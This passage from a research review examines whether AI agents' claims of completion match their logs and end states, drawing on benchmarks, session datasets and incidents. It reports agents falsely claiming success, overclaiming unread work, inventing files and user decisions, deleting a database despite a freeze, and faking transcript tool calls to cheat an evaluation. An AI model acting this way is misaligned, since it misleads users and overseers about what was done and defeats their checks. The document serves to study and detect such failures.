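Here x is the time since the last improvement, and π(x) is the chance of another one in the next step. The headroom, g, is the distance between the current score and a good score for the task. The expected size of the next improvement is μ(g), and c is the cost of the step. Continuing is worthwhile whenever D is above zero.

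A rule that stops a run after a period without progress depends only on the time since the last improvement. In the recorded runs, a longer wait made another improvement less likely, clearly on FrontierSWE and only slightly on AutoLab, but had no detectable effect on its size. Headroom, the room a run had left to improve, did affect the size. When a run was 10 points behind others by the same model on the same task, its next improvement was 6.5 points larger on AutoLab and 8.7 points larger on FrontierSWE.

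A "no progress" rule would have treated two runs by the same model alike, because both had gone about 10% of the time limit without progress. One had a score of 91 and gained only 1 more point, while the other had a score of 65 and gained 22.7.

When Zheng and colleagues added such a rule to the policy of restarting an agent after it quits, scores fell by 4.6 points on AutoLab and 11.5 on FrontierSWE. A rule based on headroom beat the best alternatives by 5.9 and 5.4 points when each had half of the time limit on average. But that rule estimated a good score from other models' runs on the same task, which an agent with a new task doesn't have. The simpler substitute they tried gained 2.4 points on AutoLab.

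"No progress" is more useful when the agent can't name anything different to try. If three listings in a row show 120 copies because the storage is full, another copy command will almost certainly fail, however many files remain.

A harness can also stop a run that it predicts will fail. *AgentStop* (2026) does this to save energy on personal devices, but warns that a wrong prediction ends a run that might have succeeded. It suggests restarting from a saved point with different instructions, passing the partial work to another model, or combining the results of several stopped runs.

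## Checking claims of completion against logs and end states

When an agent stops, its last message usually says that the work is done, and a user who doesn't check has only that message to rely on. Researchers have tested such claims in two ways. Some compare the claim with the environment state, for example by looking up a promised refund in the shop's database. A false success is a claim of completion that the state contradicts. Others compare the claim with the execution log, for example by looking for the call that opened a file. An overclaim is a report of work that the agent did not do, according to the log.

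An agent can overclaim without reporting a false success, or the reverse. Suppose the agent moving the firm's 300 files reports that it compared the folders, but the log contains no listing of the new one. That report is an overclaim even if all 300 copies exist. If instead the agent ran every command it mentions but believed 300 false success codes from the storage system, its report is a false success but not an overclaim.

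### Claims checked against a database

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. The runs came from eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. After each run, a program compares the final state with the state the task requires, so an agent can't pass just by claiming that it succeeded.

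Advani then sorted the failed runs by the agent's last message. A failed run counts as a false success if the message contains a phrase like "has been processed" or "all set" and no admission of failure. It counts as an honest failure if the message contains only an admission or a handover, such as "I cannot" or an offer to transfer the customer to a person. Messages with both or neither are ambiguous.

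| Domain | Success rate | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 78% of 1,797 runs | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 78% of 4,029 runs | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 89% of 4,050 runs | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The last three columns are shares of the failed runs. Parts of the paper's text give a range of 44% to 52% for airline and retail, which does not match these counts.

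In a hand check of 200 failed runs, a person agreed with 91.5% of the labels. But the labels depend on phrases and don't account for which database record each phrase refers to. If a customer wants one order cancelled and another refunded, and the agent only cancels the first and truthfully says so, the run fails and can count as a false success. So some of the claims counted as false successes may be partly true.

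The telecom result stands out, with only 15 failures that were false successes. Advani suggests this is because the simulated customer can check the agent's work, so an agent that announces a repair may hear that the phone still doesn't work. This remains a hypothesis because tau2-bench has only one domain of this kind, and its tasks differ from those in the other domains in more than the customer's role.

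False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures but 79% of failures by Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model from Alibaba. In the Qwen runs that Advani inspected, the model generated an explanation of why the action should have worked, then moved on to informing the customer without checking the state.

In AppWorld, agents work with simulated personal apps for email, payments, music and shopping, and finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so their claims can be checked without interpreting messages. Advani examined 1,879 failed runs in which the agent had written either status. In 1,425 of them (75.8%), it had written "success". The models were GPT-4o and three others of its generation or older. The runs came from only two of the four agent designs in the data, because the other two never wrote "fail". The figure therefore does not apply to AppWorld as a whole or to current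 agents.

The AppWorld logs give some idea of how false claims of success arise. Before making one, the agent had often made many calls that only read data, such as repeated requests for a list of payments. When it failed without claiming success, it had more often tried several times to take an action that changes data, such as placing an order.

### What a claim of success is worth

The formula for a plan checker's approvals also works for an agent's claims of success. If a share s of all runs succeed, every success ends in a claim and a share f of the failed runs do too, the share of claims that are true is

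s / (s + (1 − s)f).

In retail, 3,134 of 4,029 runs (78%) succeeded. About 421 of the 895 failed runs (47%) ended in a false claim of completion. If every successful run also ended in a claim, there were 3,555 claims, of which 88% were true. A claim of completion therefore raises the estimated chance that a run succeeded from 78% to at most 88%, and at least one claim in nine is false.

The true figure may be lower, because some successful runs probably ended without a clear claim. Some of the ambiguous failures also contain a claim alongside an admission. If all of them did, 83% of claims would be true.

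The same agent's claims are less reliable on harder tasks. If f stayed at 47% but the agent succeeded on only 30% of its tasks, 48% of its claims of success would be correct. In the AppWorld runs, the two designs that sometimes reported failure gave a status of "success" in 2,014 runs, but 1,425 of those had failed, so the status was right 29% of the time. About 24% of the runs with any status had succeeded, so a user learned almost nothing from a status of "success".

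Admissions of failure were far more reliable than claims of success. All 454 runs in which these agents wrote "fail" had failed. At least in these tests, a user can more or less trust an admission of failure but needs to check a claim of success.

### Why model judges did badly

Companies often monitor agents by having a second language model read each run and decide whether the agent completed the task. Advani tested five such judges on 295 tau2-bench runs: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. One prompt told the judge to verify a list of criteria, another told it to go through the run turn by turn, and another left out the agent's last message.

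The best combination of judge and prompt had an AUROC of 0.640 at telling false successes from true ones, where guessing would score 0.5. It used Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and left the agent's last message out of the prompt. Giving the judge the benchmark's own list of expected actions did not improve on this (0.632).

The judges seem to have taken confident language as evidence of completion. When they compared a failed run that claimed success with one that admitted failure, they rated the one that admitted it as more likely to have failed in 70% to 82% of pairs. Training an agent on such verdicts could reward it for hiding failures. The agent's closing message can't be the whole explanation, however, because removing it raised Sonnet's score only from 0.576 to 0.640. All five judges are also old models by late-2026 standards.

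The paper reports that judges did no better on AppWorld, where the best score was 0.537. That result is weak evidence of the judges' ability, because the test contained no successful runs. It compared false successes with honest failures, so a perfect judge, asked whether the agent had completed the task, would answer no every time and score 0.5.

Much simpler programs did better than the judges on tau2-bench. Advani trained classifiers that count words and pairs of words in a run and learn how strongly each one goes with false success. On tasks outside the training data, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83. The classifiers had an advantage over the judges because they learned from thousands of runs with known results which phrases accompany failure in that setting. What they learned carried over only partly to other domains. A classifier trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs,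 or the reverse, scored about 0.69 at best, and needed 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain to get back to roughly 0.8.

Signs of false success also appear outside a run's last message, so these classifiers could draw on more than the phrases behind the labels. A classifier given everything except the last message did nearly as well as one given only that message (0.924 against 0.934, on an easier split of the data).

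Advani's most striking comparison is less sound. If a team reviews the 10% of runs that look most suspicious, the classifier is said to find 72% of the false successes and the best judge 13%. The share of false successes in each pool of runs follows from the reported precision (the share of flags that were right):

share = precision × fraction flagged / fraction found.

The share of runs that were false successes is 0.50 × 0.10 / 0.72, or about 7%, for the classifier and 0.58 × 0.10 / 0.13, or about 45%, for the judge. False successes were therefore much more common in the judge's runs. When 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of runs would find only 22% of them. AUROC does not depend on this share, so the gap between 0.64 and 0.83 is the fairer comparison.

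Half of the runs that the classifier flagged at that rate were false alarms. Advani recommends using the classifier to choose which runs a person should look at, and checking the environment state directly where mistakes would be serious.

### Claims checked against the log

Many tasks have no database against which to check a claim of completion. If an agent reports that it reviewed a company's code and found no problems, the code looks the same whether the agent read all of it or none, but the log can show what the agent read.

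Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) introduced OverclaimBench in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. In each of its five tasks, the agent writes a one-page brief on a large set of files: a security audit, a review of a firm's infrastructure settings, a decision on whether to release a payments service, a check of 240 mathematical proofs, and a plan drawn from a software team's backlog. The sets range from 100 to 519 files. Nothing is broken or missing, and every set fits within the context window of each closed model. The prompt also asks the agent to report how it scoped its review.

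The study tested eight closed models in their makers' own command-line programs and four open-weight models in Claude Code. Each model tried each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three tasks involving code. This left 1,140 runs.

A program counted a file as read if the tool results contained at least one line that occurs only in that file. Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 runs (67.9%). Claude Opus 4.8 then compared each of these agents' reports with the list of files it had and hadn't read. This was an easier task than Advani's judges had, because the list already showed what the agent had done. The table shows five of the models and the total.

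| Model | Runs with unread files | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 18% | 9% | 74% |
| All twelve | 774 of 1,140 | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Smyth and colleagues count an incomplete review as misleading if it makes a false claim or doesn't disclose that it is incomplete. By that measure, 80.4% of the incomplete reviews were misleading, from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Grok-4.6 seldom made a false claim but usually didn't say its review was incomplete, so checking only for false statements would have made it seem far more honest than it was.

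Agents read something from every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed a full review in another 409. Even if they also claimed a full review in all 366, only 47% of such claims would be true. This standard is lenient, because it counts reading one line of every file as a full review. Agents read every line in only 19.3% of runs.

#### Defects that the reviews missed

Leaving a file unread does little harm if it contains nothing of interest. To measure the harm, Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects, such as a backup job that fails but reports success, in each set of files.

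| Type of run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and did not mention it | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and claimed a full review | 58.2% |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, so the poor reviews came from unread code rather than from the false claim. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the lines needed to recognise it had appeared in their tool results, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. A false claim still does harm, because a reader who doesn't know that the agent skipped half of the files probably won't have them checked.

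These rates apply to long, tedious reviews. Smyth and colleagues used large sets of files and spread the evidence across them, partly because simpler sets did not reliably lead to overclaiming. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. Five tasks are too few for a general estimate of how often agents overclaim.

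#### Claims passed on from subagents

Agents can split up a long review by starting subagents, which each do part of the work and report back. The main agent then depends on the subagents' self-reports, much as a user depends on the main agent's. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

In a separate experiment with six Claude and GPT models, they required subagents in 600 runs and forbade them in another 600:

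| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files read | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Incomplete reviews that misled | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| All reviews that misled | 46% | 31% |

Delegation improved the reviews and made users less likely to receive a misleading one. But the share of incomplete reviews that didn't mention the gap rose from 20% to 44%, and the number that did mention it fell from 66 to 12.

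If a subagent skipped a file and reported that it had finished, the main agent's context may have contained no evidence that the review was incomplete. The reviews that stayed incomplete despite delegation may also have been harder to report correctly, for instance because they were missing only a file or two. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

### Figures from the developers

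Developers publish their own tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for false claims of completion, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work.

Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a guide for programmers, cites Anthropic's card for the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work, which was 4.6% for Fable 5 and 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. Yet on OverclaimBench, Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 39 of 100 runs. The figures measure different things, and a model that summarises its coding honestly may still overstate how much it read in a long review. Newer models are also not necessarily more honest. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, is less honest under pressure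 than other recent Claude models, and more often complies when instructed to assert something it knows to be false.

In 2025 the research organisation Transluce investigated a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3, and Smyth and colleagues cite the investigation as confirmation that models claim actions they never took. OpenAI traced o3's false claims to training in which graders had rewarded attempts that merely looked successful. It then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench were still misleading. Training a model to admit that a task is impossible may not teach it to admit that it left a feasible task unfinished.

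### Error, omission and deception

An agent's report can be misleading for different reasons. The agent may be mistaken, because a tool gave it a false result or because it misread a true one. It may leave out a failure it saw. Or it may deceive the user, by saying or concealing something so that the user will believe something false. These causes need different remedies, since better tool responses would prevent many mistakes but not deception.

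When an agent reports a refund that was never issued, checking the end state can't show why, since the refund is missing whatever the reason. The log narrows down the possible reasons by showing what was in the agent's context when it wrote its report.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, made sure that the evidence of failure was there. They gave 11 models 200 tasks with an obstacle, such as a broken tool for reading files or a document that did not exist, and a tool or search that made the obstacle visible. On average, the agents failed to report the obstacle in these shares of cases:

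| Obstacle | No report of the problem |
|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file is broken | 62.5% |
| The file does not contain the answer | 76.4% |
| There is no tool for downloading the file | 72.0% |
| The file to download does not exist | 60.7% |

In 45% of cases where the requested file did not exist, agents invented a document, saved it under the requested name and gave no hint that it was invented. GPT-5 often invented a file too, but it always marked the contents as synthetic, which Guo and colleagues rightly count as honest.

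In one run, an agent stated a specific dose of a medicine after the log recorded "Dose found: None". This was not an innocent mistake about whether it had found the dose, but the result doesn't establish that the agent intended to deceive. Guo and colleagues define "upward deception" without reference to intent, as a report that makes a task look successful when the record of the run shows that it failed. They suggest that training for helpful, complete answers pushes models to fill in missing information, and that a short error message in the middle of a run is a weak signal to stop.

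An experiment with the instructions supports this. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as a multiple-choice option, which left no obvious place to report a problem. When the researchers dropped the format requirement, the rate of unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for one model, and by 22.5 and 35 percentage points for two others. This may also explain why *Fabrication After Tool Failure* found that agents were honest about failures that a tool had signalled. Explicitly telling the three models not to guess and to report any problem lowered their rates, but only to between 25% and 50%.

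An agent's false claim can be a mistake even when the log contains plenty of evidence against it. In OverclaimBench's proof review, some agents read a faulty step, restated it in its correct textbook form and certified that they had checked the argument line by line. They seem to have recognised a familiar proof and reconstructed it instead of checking the one on the page. Their claim of a line-by-line check was false, but they were not hiding the fault, because they had not noticed it.

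To better distinguish deception from ignorance, researchers vary the agent's incentive and keep the failure the same. If the report changes with the incentive, ignorance of the failure can't explain the change. *DecepEval* (2026) compared neutral runs with runs whose instructions urged the agent to report success, and found more deception in the second group on all three types of task. In one pair of runs, the agent had not changed the code it was supposed to deliver. It reported this truthfully in the neutral run, but not when warned that an honest report would bring an immediate penalty. *AgentDecept* (2026) used 477 such variations, each with a matched control without pressure. Deceptive reports were most common after orders from an authority and when tools or files were corrupt. For most of the nine models, these reports more often contained false statements than omissions.

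These comparisons are the best evidence that some false reports are more than mistakes. But they are poor evidence about ordinary use, because the agents in them were urged to report success, which users don't ordinarily do. An agent that reports falsely under that pressure is partly following instructions and only partly deceiving on its own initiative.

Agents have also tampered with the evidence. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which tests AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on an evaluation. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and tried ways of altering them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls, which cannot be explained as honest mistakes. A log can expose false claims only if the agent cannot write to it.

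## Records of real use: sessions and incidents

Records of ordinary use show how an agent's plans, actions and reports compare outside benchmarks. In these sessions, developers make vague requests, change them halfway through and may read only the agent's last message. Benchmark researchers choose the task and know in advance what a correct result looks like, but records of ordinary use rarely include an independent check of the result.

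*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a public collection of such records from programmers. Developers contribute by installing Entire.io, a tool that saves each session's prompts, replies and tool calls in a public code repository. When a developer commits code (saves it to the project's history), the tool links the commit to the session and marks which lines the agent wrote. By September 2026, the collection held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories. The contributors are early adopters who work on public code and agreed to the logging, so their sessions may not be typical.

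### Comparing the plan, the log and the report

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used an earlier release of SWE-chat, with 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls. Claude Code accounts for 82.9% of the sessions. To compare each session's plan, execution log and self-report, they translated all three into sequences of actions, using six action types: READ, WRITE, EXECUTE (running commands or tests), NETWORK (fetching something remote), ORCHESTRATE (managing task lists or subagents) and OTHER.

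Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the planned steps and the claims from the agent's prose. A program sorted these by their wording and sorted the tool calls by name and command. The "plan" combines the task list with every intention the agent stated before its last tool call, including those it formed halfway through and may later have revised.

Call the three sequences P (plan), L (log) and R (report), and write |P| for the number of items in P. LCS(P, L) is the length of their longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of items that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. The measures are:

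- divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|
- omission = 1 − (number of actions in the log that some claim refers to) / |L|
- repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

Divergence is 0 if the log contains every planned step in the planned order, and 1 if it contains none. Repair is positive if the report fits the plan better than it fits the log, and negative if it fits the log better.

Suppose an agent plans to read a settings file, edit it and run the tests. It reads two files, edits one, reads another, edits again and stops. It then reports that it has updated the settings and that all tests pass. The sequences are:

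- P = READ, WRITE, EXECUTE
- L = READ, READ, WRITE, READ, WRITE
- R = WRITE, EXECUTE

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 1 − 2/3 | 0.33 |
| Omission | 1 − 1/5 | 0.80 |
| Repair | 2/2 − 1/2 | 0.50 |

The log contains two of the three planned steps in order. Both of the report's claims match the plan, but only the claim about the settings matches an action in the log. The report therefore omits the other four of the five logged actions, and repair is positive because more of its claims match the plan than match the log.

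#### What the sessions contained

Divergence between plan and log averaged 0.357 in the 2,646 sessions that had both. On average, agents left 27.7% of their planned steps undone. Divergence is higher partly because it also counts steps agents took out of order.

In the 5,115 sessions with both a log and a report, the reports referred to 9.4% of the actions. About a third of the reports' claims described outcomes, such as a fixed bug, rather than actions.

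The median repair score was zero across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, and 38.7% of them had a positive score. Repair rose steeply with divergence, and was about 0.77 higher in sessions with complete divergence than in those where the agent followed its plan exactly. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that agents report what they did when they follow their plans, but that when agents depart from a plan, their reports make the work sound closer to it than it was. They call this narrative repair, and connect it with Suchman's view that people describe their actions afterwards as if they had followed a plan.

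Some of the claims checked by hand were unsupported. One was the "All tests pass" report mentioned earlier, from an agent that had only searched the test files. Another agent reported that it had created a pull request, which is a proposal to merge code into a project. Its log contained eleven calls that inspected an automated test run, but none that created a pull request. Other claims were accurate. For example, one agent reported posting a review comment, and its log contained a single call that did so.

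Some claims included numbers that nobody could check from the log, such as "modified 39 files" where the log showed a handful of edits and a commit. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that the agent may have believed it had reached the state it described, and reported this as if it had observed it. They do not treat these claims as inventions.

### How far to trust these measures

The figure of one action in eleven mostly reflects how short the reports are. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report had four claims. Each claim could match at most one action, so even "I edited the twelve test files" counts as covering only one. If all four claims matched, the report would still omit 93% of the actions. If three matched, it would omit 94.9%, the median in the study.

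A second test has the same weakness. Haiku read only the report and tried to list the types of action in the log. Its lists had a mean F1 score of 0.202 and a median of 0.143. But a list of four actions, all correct, would score only 2 × 4 / (4 + 59) = 0.127 against a log of 59 actions. Users learn little about the process from such reports, but low scores on these two measures do not show that the reports are false.

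#### The failed check on false claims

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims were unsupported. Simple rules settled 45.2% of the claims, for example by looking for the file name in the log, and a language model judged most of the others. To check the model, a person judged 99 of its claims without seeing its verdicts:

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
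| Person: supported | 29 | 7 |
| Person: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The model and the person agreed on 55 of the 99 claims (56%), compared with about 45% expected by chance. This gives a Cohen's κ of 0.185, far too low for the model's verdicts to be usable. The model was much too lenient. The person rejected 37 of the 66 claims it accepted.

The study's estimate that 35.3% of claims were unsupported depends on these verdicts, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusions from it. They call it a lower bound because the model was lenient. The estimate is probably too low, but it is not a strict lower bound, because the model also rejected seven claims that the person accepted. The person rejected 64% of the sampled claims, but that rate is not a better estimate, because the sample contained only claims that the rules could not settle and the researchers balanced it across the model's verdicts.

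#### A link built into the formulas

The finding about narrative repair does not depend on the failed judge, but its measurements are coarse. A typical report has four claims, so each half of the repair formula can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The six action types are also so broad that an agent that planned to edit one file but edited a different one counts as having followed its plan.

A more serious problem is that the definitions of divergence and repair already link them. If the log contains the whole plan in order, it also contains every part of the plan that the report repeats. The log then fits the report at least as well as the plan does, so repair can't be positive when divergence is zero. In general,

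repair ≤ divergence × |P| / |R|.

With the typical six planned steps and four claims, the highest possible repair score is 0 when divergence is 0, 0.5 when divergence is one third, and 1 when divergence is two thirds or more. The lowest possible score is −1 in every case. Average repair would therefore probably rise with divergence even if agents ignored their plans when writing their reports.

For example, suppose an agent ends every session by claiming that it has updated the settings and that all tests pass. If it carries out the plan from the earlier example in full, divergence and repair are both 0. If it skips the tests, divergence rises to 0.33 and repair to 0.50. The report is the same in both sessions, so the rise in repair does not mean that the report moved closer to the plan.

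Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked whether the lengths of the three sequences could explain the relationship. Controlling for length reduced the coefficient only from 0.77 to 0.73, but it does not remove the built-in limit. A better check would pair each plan and log with a report of similar length from another session and recalculate the coefficient. Only the resulting drop would be evidence that agents lean towards their own plans.

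An accurate report that lists actions in the order they happened always fits the log perfectly, so its repair score can't be above zero. A report with a positive score must therefore contain a claim with no matching action, describe the actions in a different order, or include a claim that the program put in the wrong category. The hand-checked cases show that reports do sometimes contain claims with no matching action, but we don't know how often.

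#### Departures from the plan and later corrections

The odds that a developer later corrected the agent's code, by changing or removing it, did not vary with divergence (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich consider the interval tight enough to rule out a meaningful effect. However, it still includes odds from about a quarter lower to a third higher after complete divergence than after none, and errors in measuring divergence would hide part of any real effect.

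Later changes to the code are also a rough measure of whether the agent went wrong. Baumann and colleagues found that only 59.4% of the code that agents produced survived into commits, and that users of Claude Code interrupted the agent or pushed back for about half of their prompts. Developers evidently have many reasons for changing an agent's work. Still, the result is evidence against treating every departure from a plan as a warning sign, and it fits Liu and colleagues' finding that strict compliance does not always help.

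Reports omitted 1.6 percentage points more of the actions in the sessions that needed correction than in the others, a difference too small to help a developer decide which sessions to check.

### False reports that developers noticed

Another way to find false reports is to look for developers' objections. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 sessions. Of these, 5,785 came from SWE-chat, so the results are not fully independent of the study of plans and reports. The other 14,789 came from SpecStory, a tool that exports chats with coding agents, and most took place in code editors such as Cursor.

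OpenAI's GPT-5.4 searched each session for breakdowns in which the developer had corrected the agent or complained. It then reviewed its own findings and discarded almost half of them, often because the missing action could have happened outside the chat log. Two people checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93% of that sample genuine.

The most common problems were the following. An episode could have more than one, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

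| Problem | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit instruction | 38.33% |
| The agent misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% |
| The agent misreported its own work | 22.58% |
| The agent wrote faulty code | 17.82% |

In one session, the developer asked the agent to check a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten items were complete and that the whole chain of functions was in place. When the developer then tried the feature, the program failed because the database had no column for the new data, a fault the completed checklist had not revealed.

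The 22.58% is a share of the problems developers complained about, not of sessions or reports. It amounts to about 3,640 episodes in 20,574 sessions, or at most 18% of sessions, since one session can contain several episodes. The method misses any false report that the developer believed, or noticed and fixed without comment. It can also count honest mistakes, because Tang and colleagues did not try to separate them from knowingly false reports.

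Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of breakdowns per developer message fell, while the share of breakdowns that involved a false report rose. Because the total was falling, the larger share does not mean that agents misreported their work more often. Part of the rise may also come from developers' shift toward command-line sessions, where false reports made up 26.66% of breakdowns, compared with 20.36% in code editors. The share also rose within each type of session, but not by a statistically significant amount.

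In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Transluce (2026) looked for false reports in 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and its own staff's work, whether or not the developer had objected. Claude Opus 5 searched each transcript for "overselling", meaning claims that would give the user too favourable a picture when the agent had the evidence for an accurate one. When Opus 5 rated a case as severe, GPT-5.6 Sol made the best argument that the agent had done nothing wrong, and could overturn the verdict.

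Transluce found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions. A false claim counted as severe only if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. Reasonable mistakes did not count. Transluce also found omissions harder to detect than false statements, because finding them required checking the entire transcript.

The 1.8% rate is the share of all sessions with a severe case, while the 22.58% rate is the share of visible breakdowns with a false report of any severity, so the two are compatible. Neither is comparable with the much higher rates on OverclaimBench, whose long file reviews give agents more opportunity to leave work undone. None of these studies measures how often final reports in ordinary use are materially false.

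### Three incidents

Transcripts often leave out how the files or databases stood afterwards. In three well-documented cases, users found out.

#### The Gemini CLI file loss

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta reported losing files while using Google's Gemini CLI. The agent tried to move them into a folder that did not exist, and each file overwrote the one before.

The agent then admitted the loss in a message that a commenter quotes in a Hacker News thread, copied on the site frontpage. It wrote that its commands had sent the files "to an unknown location" and that it could not search outside the project folder. According to the AI Incident Database, the move commands had instead overwritten all but one of the files, so searching other folders would not have recovered the others.

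The accounts also differ on the first error. The agent wrote that the command to create the folder had probably failed silently, while the AI Incident Database describes the agent as misinterpreting a failed command. The agent misread its own log if the command returned an error, but had no warning in the log if the command returned nothing. Gupta's bug report included what the database calls a purported record of the full session, which is better evidence on this point than the agent's explanation.

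#### The Replit database deletion

In the same month, Jason Lemkin was building software with an agent from the company Replit. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the code.

The project's instructions prohibited further changes without explicit permission, but they did not stop the agent from running the command. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* (2025) quotes the agent repeating this rule and admitting that it had broken it.

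The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and it worked, according to his posts quoted in ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident*. A Hackaday article repeated the false claim, stating that Replit had no rollback features and that everything was lost.

In the AppWorld runs that Advani studied, whenever an agent admitted failure, the task had failed. The Gemini and Replit agents were also right that something had gone badly wrong, but wrong about the state they had left behind. After a failure, a user therefore needs to inspect the state before deciding what can be recovered.

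#### Sixteen answers that nobody gave

Transluce describes a case in which the agent's report can be disproved from the log alone. A user started a planning process in which the agent was supposed to ask questions and save the answers in a file that other agents would later treat as settled. The tool for asking questions was broken, and all sixteen calls returned a message that the user had answered, but with no answer included.

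After each empty result, the agent reasoned as if the user had made a specific choice, such as "Keep both versions". It saved these choices as decisions, committed the file and gave the user a summary headed "Decisions Captured". The user replied that they were confused, because nobody had asked them anything. The agent admitted that it had made up all the decisions, and the file was removed from the project before it did any lasting damage.

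The danger was that later agents would use a self-report as a plan. They would have had no reason to doubt the file, and could have followed it while building something the user had never asked for.

| | Gemini CLI | Replit | Invented decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned or allowed | Create a folder and move the files into it | No changes without permission | Ask the user and save the answers |
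| Logged | A failed attempt to create the folder, then the moves | A database command, according to Hackaday | Sixteen calls with empty answers |
| True | No folder, and one file left | Database deleted but recoverable | The user had decided nothing |
| Reported | The files are in an unknown location | The data is gone for good | The user made a dozen decisions |

#### What makes a case public

These incidents prove that such failures happen, but not how often. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many times agents moved files or changed databases, including times when nothing went wrong. Two public cases in one month could mean that one session in ten thousand ends in such a loss, or one in ten million, depending on how many sessions there were and how many affected users wrote about their losses.

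Public cases also probably overrepresent dramatic losses and underrepresent false reports that nobody noticed. People are more likely to publish an account of a lost database than of a failed copy that left the originals intact. In both 2025 cases, the agent admitted the failure, which alerted the user and gave journalists something to quote. If an agent loses one file among hundreds and reports success, the failure may never appear in an incident database.

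Experienced users' accounts have a similar problem. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes frequent overselling, but warns that its author's way of working makes this more common and more visible. The author often gives agents very difficult tasks with results that are hard to check, and lets them run for a long time without supervision.

Individual cases are more useful for finding out how a failure works. In *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, a user of the code editor Cursor describes a loss much like Gupta's. The agent wrote a renaming script that relied on a feature of the bash shell but ran it in zsh. The script gave about 883 images the same new name, so each renamed file replaced the previous one until only one was left. Since the product and the initial error were different from those in Gupta's case, a better model or a more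 reliable folder command would not remove the whole risk. In both cases, listing the files after the first two moves would have shown one file where there should have been two.

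## Studies of people who approve plans and check results

A person can catch an agent's mistakes by reviewing its plan before it acts or by checking its work afterwards. In experiments, people often trusted flawed plans and accepted wrong results, often with confidence.

### What approval changes

Approval turns a plan from the agent's forecast into a record of what a person permitted. Suppose the firm approves the five-step plan for moving its client files. The agent may then delete the originals, but only after it has compared the counts. *Waypoint* similarly describes acceptance as permission for a limited proposal, not as certification of the plan or a prediction of the code.

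Approval is also weak evidence that the person understood the plan. *Waypoint* reports interviews with 10 software practitioners, conducted before its system was designed. Six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or passed plans through with little review. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the change or expected to inspect the result. But another practitioner barely reviewed the finished code, having already seen it in the plan. Someone who did both would check neither the plan nor the code carefully.

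### A plan format designed for review

The system that the researchers built gives every plan a fixed structure:

- the scope of the work, what it excludes, and which sources the agent could not reach;
- the agent's assumptions, with the evidence for each;
- the main decisions, with the alternatives it rejected;
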